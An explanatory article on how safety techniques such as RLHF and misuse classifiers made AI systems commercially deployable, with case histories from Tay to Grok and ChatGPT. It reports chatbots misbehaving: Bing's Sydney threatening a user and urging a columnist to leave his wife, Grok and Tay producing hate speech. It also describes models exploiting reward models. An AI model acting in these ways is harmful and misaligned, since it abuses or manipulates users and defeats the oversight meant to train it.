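# Safety techniques that made AI systems commercially deployable, from RLHF to misuse classifiers

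## What it means for a safety technique to make a system deployable

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company first had to develop safeguards to catch the model's most dangerous outputs, especially those useful for hacking. In June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with new misuse classifiers. These are separate AI systems that look for harmful requests and, in this product, pass them to a weaker model.

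A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from an AI system. Anthropic added the classifiers to make misuse rarer, and this also allowed it to open the product to everyone, less than three months after it had judged no existing safeguard good enough, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Several other techniques in commercial AI have also made each use of a system less likely to do harm and were followed by far more use. Whether total harm rose or fell depends on the size of these two changes and on what the developer would have done without the technique.

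### From raw model to product

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the research. The result is called a base model, and it has learned grammar, facts and many skills.

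A pretrained language model does not reliably answer the requests it is given. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) includes an example in which GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences and produced more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. The output is a reasonable prediction of web text, where lists of similar questions are common. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, describes this as capability without a response policy. Pretraining data includes tutorials, forum threads and transcripts, some with direct answers and others with unfinished questions or quoted mistakes, and the training objective does not single out the helpful ones. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is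 "very different" from safely doing the task a user wants.

Customers did buy access to the raw model. Fortune (2022) described access to the GPT models as OpenAI's sole commercial product, and customers could get good results from GPT-3 with carefully written prompts. But GPT-3 also reproduced falsehoods and abuse, and using it took a programmer's patience, which most of the general public lacks.

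### Where a safeguard can act

Developers can intervene first in the training data, by removing texts that teach dangerous skills or, for an image generator, nude pictures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Developers can also build safeguards into the model through training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce outputs that a second model, fitted to human comparisons of outputs, scores highly. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. Developers then attack the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards, and train it further on the cases where it fails.

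Systems outside the model check requests and answers. A misuse classifier blocks those it flags as harmful. A content filter blocks general unwanted material, such as hate or sexual content, and business customers can usually adjust how strict it is.

Access rules determine who gets the system and in what form. With staged access, the developer releases the system to a small group first and to wider groups later. With trusted access, the developer gives vetted users a less restricted version.

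The developer continues monitoring after release. It stores records of use, searches them for attacks spread across many innocent-looking requests, and cuts off the accounts responsible.

None of these techniques is reliable alone, so developers stack them, which they call defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts at a prompt injection (an input built to get round the safeguards) still succeed about half the time, according to developers' own figures. Checks, access rules and monitoring work only while the developer controls the machines that run the model, so they all fail together when it publishes the weights, which is common. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model unmonitored and train the refusals away.

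Safeguards also make a system less useful. A classifier strict enough to miss little misuse will also block some harmless requests (false positives). This balance can change after launch. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2, the November version, blocks about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), and says the safeguards are as robust as before.

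### The barriers a safeguard can remove

Systems stay off the market for different reasons, and "deployable" means something different for each.

The most obvious barrier to deployment is that a system isn't useful, and a safety technique that removes this barrier also improves the product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained by RLHF, and found that human raters preferred the smaller model's answers. In January 2022, OpenAI made models of this kind, called InstructGPT, the default for its customers, and described this as the first use of its alignment research in its product.

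A system that does its job well can also embarrass its maker. OpenAI conceded in the same announcement that the InstructGPT models produced sexual and violent content without being explicitly asked. Much of that content would be legal, but few companies want it under their name. OpenAI promised to supplement the training with content filters, reviews of customers' applications and monitoring.

Unlike embarrassment, legal liability carries penalties set by a court or regulator. Careful selection of training data, for example, can lower the seller's liability by reducing copyright and privacy violations.

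Customers' demands can also be a barrier to deployment, and they sometimes conflict with safeguards. Anthropic's terms of June 2026 required it to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days so that it could search for complex attacks, but many business customers expect a supplier to keep none of their data. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company had predicted that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success". In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) set out a redesign, developed with more than 100 customers, that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the redesign was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, putting their demand ahead of the safeguard.

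Some developers also set their own safety thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count at least 12 companies that have published or announced frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities would trigger stronger protections or a delayed release. Many of the commitments are voluntary, and the frameworks often don't specify an acceptable level of risk. Each company usually decides whether it has met its own rules, although outsiders may test the safeguards first.

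Government permission became a practical barrier to deployment in the United States in 2026. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). The government also restricted Fable 5 in June and lifted the limits after Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks (Bloomberg, in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The administration had still not published its framework in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

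Each barrier to deployment has a different test. Satisfied customers are enough to show that a system is useful, even if misuse has increased. A low rate of visible failures is enough to keep the system from embarrassing its developer. Only the developer's own risk threshold and the government's permission are likely to depend on rare, severe harm, and they can account for that harm only as well as someone has measured it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its own technique may make a model easier to misuse, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones. A successful launch is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard made each use safer.

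### Offsetting

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, in the text that the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. For a product on sale it helps to add the number of occasions on which harm could happen:

expected harm = N × p × s

Here N is the number of uses, p the chance that a single use does harm, and s the severity of that harm. Suppose a safeguard lowers p from p0 to p1 while use rises from N0 to N1, with severity unchanged. Total harm falls only if

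N1 × p1 < N0 × p0

A safeguard reduces total expected harm only if use grows by a smaller factor than the chance of harm per use falls. Offsetting occurs when the safeguard leads the developer to release more, sooner or to more people, which cancels some or all of the safety gain. Economists have long debated a similar effect in car safety.

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model to a small group, and a year of that use causes 1 unit of harm. The developer then adds a classifier that cuts the chance of harm per use by 95% and sells the model to the public, which raises use 100-fold. Yearly harm rises to 100 × 0.05 = 5 units. With use unchanged, the classifier would have cut harm to 0.05 units, so the added use accounts for the other 4.95. Total harm would have stayed below its original level if use had grown less than 20-fold.

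Now suppose that the developer would have sold the model to the public anyway, classifier or not. Harm without the classifier would have been 100, so the classifier has cut it to one twentieth, and there is no offsetting, because the safeguard caused none of the additional use. The safeguard, the model and the customers are identical in both stories. All that differs is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the safeguard, and cases between the two are easy to construct:

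| Without the classifier (invented figures) | Harm in the first year without it | Harm with classifier and wide release | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release continues | 1 | 5 | Five times as much |
| Wide release six months later, unguarded | 50.5 | 5 | About one tenth |
| Wide release at once, unguarded | 100 | 5 | One twentieth |

The example understates the relative harm of the wide release because it gives every user the same p, whereas a developer that restricts access picks people it trusts. If those users were only a tenth as likely as the public to do harm, the expected harm from the limited release would be 0.1, and the guarded public release would be 50 times worse. Severity can also change, for example when a safeguard leads a developer to sell a more capable model than it otherwise would have.

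A rival's release is the hardest counterfactual to handle. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with no classifier, people who mean harm have good reason to use that one, so the guarded product adds little harm and prevents little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and proposes this comparison for models with public weights. It also warns that small increases can add up. If every developer compares its product with its rivals' latest, each release may look harmless while the total risk grows. The report puts the best public-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which suggests that withholding a model often delays public access to its capabilities only by months.

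### Effects beyond the product

The formula counts direct harm, meaning damage that people do with a system or that the system does itself. A safeguard that opens a market also has indirect effects. Sales bring revenue and attract investment, which can fund a more capable successor, and competitors may rush their own releases in response. The Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times presented the November versions of Fable and Mythos as helping Anthropic compete with OpenAI and other rivals shortly before its share listing.

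Income also makes it more expensive to withhold the next model. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November 2026, days after that listing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But income also funds safety work, and Anthropic used a six-week delay in training its next model to move technical staff to that work. Nobody has a good way to turn such effects into values of N, p and s. It seems better to consider them separately from direct harm than to let a guess about competition determine the result.

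Judging a particular safeguard then takes answers to four questions:

1. Which barrier did it remove? What the developer gave as its reason before the release is better evidence than what it claimed afterwards.
2. Which counterfactual is the most plausible: no release, a later one, the same release without the safeguard, or a rival's? Nobody can observe this directly, so the answer rests on dates, stated plans and what competitors were selling.
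3. What happened to harm per use? Most of the evidence comes from tests, often the developer's own, and there is little on how well safeguards hold up across real uses.
4. What happened to exposure, that is, how much people use the system, how many of them there are, and with what capabilities? Price belongs here too: Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for the restricted Mythos Preview and $10 for Fable 5.

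## Chatbots withdrawn or restricted after launch, from Tay to Grok

Between 2016 and 2025, several companies released chatbots with weak, untested or badly chosen safeguards. What happened to those products is some of the best evidence on whether developers could have sold chatbots without safety tuning, meaning RLHF, refusal training or any other training that makes a model's own output less harmful. The withdrawals do not prove that a commercial product required safety tuning. If it did, all the use that followed the arrival of RLHF, beneficial and harmful, would count as its effect.

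According to a December 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, journalists respond to every corporate chatbot launch by tricking the bot into saying something offensive, and the company then either recalls it or promises to do better. Only the recalls support the inference that chatbots needed safety techniques to be commercially deployable.

### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated a young American woman and adapted to what people wrote to it. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, later wrote that the team had built in filters and tested the bot with varied groups of users. Within hours Tay was repeating users' racist and political provocations and then generating its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" and took the bot offline in less than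 a day. Lee apologized that Friday, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test on 30 March, and it began posting about drugs. Microsoft took it down again and never relaunched it. The company's next English-language chatbot, Zo, launched that December, avoided politics and religion, and ran until 2019.

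Microsoft had also been running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014, two years before it launched Tay. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese people messaged XiaoIce every day, often when they were heartbroken or out of work. Chinese internet censorship may partly explain why XiaoIce lasted longer than Tay, but Tay's users clearly mattered a great deal.

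Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users within weeks, according to The Star's *South Korean online chatbot suspended for hate speech* (2021). Scatter Lab said it had blocked certain words and phrases in advance. Luda still called lesbians "disgusting" and used a racial slur for Black people, according to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). The company suspended it in January 2021.

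Luda also had a legal problem that training it to be polite would not have fixed. Scatter Lab had built it from about 9.4 billion messages that some 600,000 users of its other apps had sent on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator found eight violations of the law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $93,000, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (Iruda is the bot's Korean name). The technology news site Verdict reports that the data covered 200,000 children under 14, and that training data containing names ended up on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

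Luda returned on 27 October 2022, 21 months after the suspension. The first version picked its replies from a store of real messages. The second generated new sentences with Scatter Lab's own model, which the company had fine-tuned on what it considered good conversation, as Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* explains. It also ran on the company's own platform instead of Facebook. Because Scatter Lab changed the model, the way it produced replies and the platform together, nobody can say how much the fine-tuning contributed to Luda's return.

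### Meta's two demos of 2022

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. It had more protection than Tay or Luda, most of it outside the model. The technical paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), describes a classifier that checked each reply before the user saw it, and a list of suspect keywords. If either flagged the reply, the bot changed the subject. The same checks ran on the user's messages, and topics such as self-harm or covid triggered prewritten answers. The researchers had trained safety into BlenderBot 2 itself, but they switched to a separate classifier because their evaluations suggested it was safer and kept the conversation just as engaging.

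Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that within days of its launch, BlenderBot 3 was repeating stereotypes about Jewish people and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Meta kept the demo online. In a note added to Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), research director Joelle Pineau called the offensive replies "painful" to see but argued that public demos were important for closing the gap between such systems and a usable product. She reported that users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

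Meta later paid raters to judge a sample of the 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share, as Xu, Ju and colleagues describe in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. About 30% of users had been adversarial or had sent toxic messages. The raters found 0.6% of the bot's replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and up to 2.4% in adversarial ones. If users in both groups received about the same number of replies each, the overall rate was about 1.1%, ten times what users had flagged. Hostile users roughly quadrupled the failure rate, even though BlenderBot 3, unlike Tay, wasn't learning from them as they typed. Meta used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, and reports that the share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.

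Galactica, Meta's language model for science, was publicly available for a much shorter time. Meta trained it on 48 million papers, as well as textbooks, encyclopedias and other scientific sources. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Galactica* that the model was less toxic and less biased than comparable models. Accuracy was a bigger problem. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, the largest version chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT, Meta's general-purpose model. The researchers themselves called this low. They had mixed example tasks into the pretraining data instead of training the model to follow instructions afterward. They wrote that some way of verifying outputs was "critical" for production use.

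Meta launched a public demo of Galactica anyway in mid-November 2022. The model wrote correctly formatted scientific prose whether or not the content was true, and Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called the result "alarmingly plausible nonsense". The team paused the demo on 17 November, within three days of the launch. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) notes that Galactica had at least avoided the bigotry usual for such bots. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*, attribute the withdrawal to the model's fabrications and disappointing performance. The demo never returned, but Meta left the weights online for anyone with the hardware to run them. The model card, Meta AI's *Galactica 120B* (2022), names researchers as the main intended users.

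### Bing and Grok stayed on the market

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chat version of its search engine Bing to people on a waiting list. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and was code-named Sydney internally. Microsoft had given it written rules and a filter that deleted some replies after they began to appear. Researchers still dispute how much training on human feedback it had received. In long conversations, its replies could become hostile or infatuated. It threatened a student who had published its hidden rules, and in a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

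Microsoft found that the trouble came mostly in long conversations, and wrote on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and lead it to adopt a tone the company had not intended. Two days later it limited users to five turns per conversation (a turn is one question and one answer) and 50 a day. The limits made little difference to most people, since by Microsoft's count only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The company raised the per-conversation limit to six turns within a week and to 30 by June, and it dropped the waiting list in May.

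Microsoft's limit on conversation length lowered the chance of harm per conversation by preventing the longest ones, which let the company keep the product open. As Microsoft improved the system, it allowed longer conversations and admitted more people, which brought back some of the risk the limit had removed.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and switched off Grok's text replies on X.

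On 12 July xAI apologised. It said that the underlying model was not at fault and blamed an update that, for 16 hours, had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Outsiders could see the change in Grok's instructions because xAI publishes them, but the rest of the explanation comes only from the company.

The commercial damage was slight. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, and text replies resumed within days. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

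### Chatbots kept from the public in 2022

Google described a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in January 2022. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to label replies that broke safety objectives, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias, and used the labels to train a classifier. LaMDA generated several candidate replies to each message, the classifier removed those it judged unsafe, and the system showed the best of the rest. The researchers found that making the model larger improved the quality of conversation but did much less for safety. The labelled data improved both, although LaMDA still scored below humans on safety and on backing its claims with sources.

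From August 2022 Google let small groups try LaMDA in narrow demos but did not release it as a product. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google employees asked at a company meeting in December whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to CNBC's account in Entrepreneur. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* explains that the risk was larger for Google because it provides search results to billions of people, who must be able to trust them.

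Google's caution did not last long. By early February, Fortune (2023) reported, Google had asked one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". On 6 February it announced Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Dean had been right about the reputational risk, but Google still opened Bard to the public in March. The obvious change since December was the competition, and it is hard to identify any safety technique that Google gained in those weeks.

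Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Dario Amodei told Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected that withholding Claude was right but called it "not totally clear-cut", since the race began anyway. In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said that an arms race might not have left enough time to build such systems safely.

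All three accounts date from after ChatGPT's launch, when having held back was good for Anthropic's reputation, so they are weaker evidence than a statement from 2022 would be. They are consistent with one another, though, and none describes Claude as too badly behaved to sell. Perrigo estimates that the decision to hold back probably cost the company billions of dollars.

### Does bad behaviour end a product?

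Tay is the best case for inferring that chatbots need safety tuning to stay in service. Microsoft withdrew it solely because of its offensive output and made its return conditional on better protection. A successor that avoided risky topics lasted for years. But Tay's particular weakness was that it learned from hostile users in public, and Microsoft could have removed that weakness through ordinary engineering, without safety tuning, by freezing the model before launch.

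Luda's case partly supports the inference. Hate speech led to the chatbot's suspension, but the privacy violations would have stopped the first version anyway.

Galactica is weaker evidence for safety training than it first appears. It was less toxic than its peers, and Meta withdrew it because it presented false claims as science. About two weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which was trained with human feedback. It also invented facts and references, but the public embraced it. The training may have helped by making ChatGPT more useful and more likely to admit ignorance. But Meta had also promised more, offering Galactica as a tool for organising scientific knowledge, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview that made mistakes.

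The inference fails for BlenderBot 3, Bing and Grok, all of which stayed available after well-publicised bad behaviour. BlenderBot 3 matters least, because it was a free demo with no customers to lose. Bing is a stronger counterexample, although Microsoft had to impose a crude limit on conversation length to keep it available while the company worked on the model. The Grok incident is weak evidence about missing safety tuning, because xAI attributed the fault to the instructions and code around the model. It does show that a product can survive a lot of bad behaviour when its owner also owns the platform and markets the bot as blunt.

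LaMDA and the first Claude suggest that safety tuning alone is not enough to get a system released. LaMDA had been through more safety training than Tay or Galactica, but Google held it back until pressure from a rival led it to release the model. Anthropic also held back the first Claude, saying it worried about how competitors would react.

The owners' incentives explain these outcomes better than safety tuning does. Tay, Luda and BlenderBot 3 ran on weak models and offered little beyond amusement, so their owners lost little by taking them down. Bing's chatbot gave Microsoft a rare chance to take search users from Google, and withdrawing it would have meant giving that up. Owners also differed in how much a bad answer could damage their reputation. Google had more to lose than OpenAI did, and Microsoft in 2016 had more to lose than xAI in 2025. Public tolerance may also have grown over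 the decade. With only eight cases, most of them known because something went wrong, nobody can properly separate these influences.

Business customers had also been buying access to the raw GPT-3 before OpenAI made InstructGPT the default, so a language model could be sold without safety tuning. A chatbot for the general public is harder to sell, but Bing suggests that a company with enough at stake would have managed it by using waiting lists, short conversations and blocked topics. Without RLHF, a later or narrower release therefore seems more plausible than no release, probably from a company with less of a reputation to protect. If so, RLHF accounts for only part of the use that followed.

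## Human feedback training and the launch of ChatGPT

RLHF started as a way to teach computers tasks whose goal nobody could write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. This works well for a video game with a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple formula for success at that task will often reward behaviour that nobody wants. The researchers linked this problem to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's, so safety was part of the motive from the beginning.

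People can't score every action, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A second neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Collecting judgments throughout training helped, because otherwise the program could exploit mistakes in the second network.

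Researchers next used the method to train language models to continue a text in a given style and to write summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to almost any written request to create InstructGPT.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after screening them partly on how well they recognised harmful text. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from customers, but the contractors had to invent the earliest ones because people using the raw GPT-3 seldom phrased requests as instructions. OpenAI then continued GPT-3's training on these demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learned by predicting the next word, but the texts now paired requests with helpful answers.

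Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so the contractors then ranked answers that the model had produced, between four and nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. For one prompt, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is:

loss = −(1/M) × Σ log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

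Here x is the prompt, a is the answer that the contractor ranked higher in a pair, and b is the one ranked lower. The reward model's scores for them are r(x, a) and r(x, b). Σ sums over the M pairs in a ranking. A ranking of K answers has M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.

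Suppose a contractor prefers a short, correct answer to a long, evasive one, but the reward model scores them 0.5 and 1.5. The difference is −1 and σ(−1) is 0.27, so the reward model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 27%. The loss for this pair is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If the scores become 1.5 and 0.5, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Only the gap between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

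The reinforcement learning comes last. The fine-tuned model answers prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises this objective:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

E stands for an average and y for the model's answer to prompt x. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the fine-tuned model it started from. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far the model has drifted, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. In the last term, z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight given to the model's ability to predict such text. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

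The drift penalty is needed because the reward model only imitates human judgment. If a model is trained too hard to raise its reward scores, it learns to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. For example, if a 200-token answer scores 2 and each token has become 1.5 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm of the answer's probability ratio is about 81. With β at 0.02, the penalty is about 1.6, which reduces the reward from 2 to 0.4. In OpenAI's tests, people gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 and at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

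### What the training changed

Raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They still preferred it in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences. The main test prompts came from customers of early InstructGPT models. This probably favoured InstructGPT, but the results hardly changed on prompts customers wrote for GPT-3.

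The source of the training data mattered. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that public collections lean towards tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

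The results on truthfulness were good but less consistent. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. An automatic scorer showed a bigger rise for the full-size model, from 25% to 69%, but the paper's acknowledgements credit two of the test's creators with pointing out that automatic scoring overstated the gains. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which raters preferred to the full-size GPT-3, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size, so the raters' preference is poor evidence of accuracy.

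InstructGPT also made up facts less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the hallucination rate fell from 41% to 21%.

Toxicity improved only under certain instructions. The researchers gave the models thousands of sentence openings to complete and ran the completions through Perspective, an automatic tool that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. The full-size models had these averages:

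| Instruction given with the text | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, no less toxic when given no such instruction, and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. All three results are consistent with a model that has learned to follow instructions. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, which check whether a model finds a sentence more likely with one group in it than with another. Asking it to be respectful made its measured bias slightly worse.

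One pair of samples in the paper shows how this affected misuse. Asked how to shoplift without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the problem, but they also state that InstructGPT follows harmful instructions in most cases.

This followed from OpenAI's instructions to the contractors, who put helpfulness to the user first during training and prioritized truth and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues left training the model to refuse requests for later work, partly because whether an answer is harmful depends on how it is used. Someone building a toxicity detector, for instance, needs toxic examples.

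### The alignment tax

Aligning a model can make it worse at other things, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests, and Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high alignment tax would encourage developers to use more capable but unaligned models.

A stronger drift penalty did not solve the problem, even when the researchers raised β to 100 times its usual value. Mixing in pretraining text, the γ term in the objective, worked much better. These are the scores of the full-size models when the prompt included worked examples (higher is better):

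| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: picking a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2: answering questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding pretraining text did not fully reverse the losses. Without worked examples, the score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under RLHF alone and recovered only to 15.2 with the pretraining text.

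Training with human feedback took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second. For the full-size model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and OpenAI's trial runs, but Ouyang and colleagues put the whole cost, including these, at a fraction of GPT-3's.

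For that price, OpenAI got a model that its raters strongly preferred to GPT-3. A developer who didn't care about safety would still have paid for the model, so RLHF differs from safeguards that only restrict what a product does.

### ChatGPT's release and early growth

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company had fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, an updated version of GPT-3. OpenAI (2022) said it used the same method as for InstructGPT, apart from the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. To provide data for the reward model, trainers ranked alternative replies from their own conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

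OpenAI also used its Moderation API, a filter separate from the model, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe text. The company expected the filter to miss some harmful content and produce some false positives. In its announcement, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figures. The InstructGPT results support the claim about untruthful outputs better than the claim about harmful ones.

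The team prepared for ChatGPT's release much as it had for earlier ones. Staff and outside groups tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and a set of trusted users tested it early. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in Heaven (2023), *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that because InstructGPT and similar models were already available, the team thought ChatGPT was fit to release if it was more factual and safer than they were. Limited tests suggested that it was. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs the team found.

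This compares harm per use and leaves out the number of users, which OpenAI badly underestimated. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Many employees, some in safety roles, hadn't noticed the launch, according to the same account. Even if ChatGPT was safer per use than its predecessors, the unexpected amount of use could easily have outweighed the difference.

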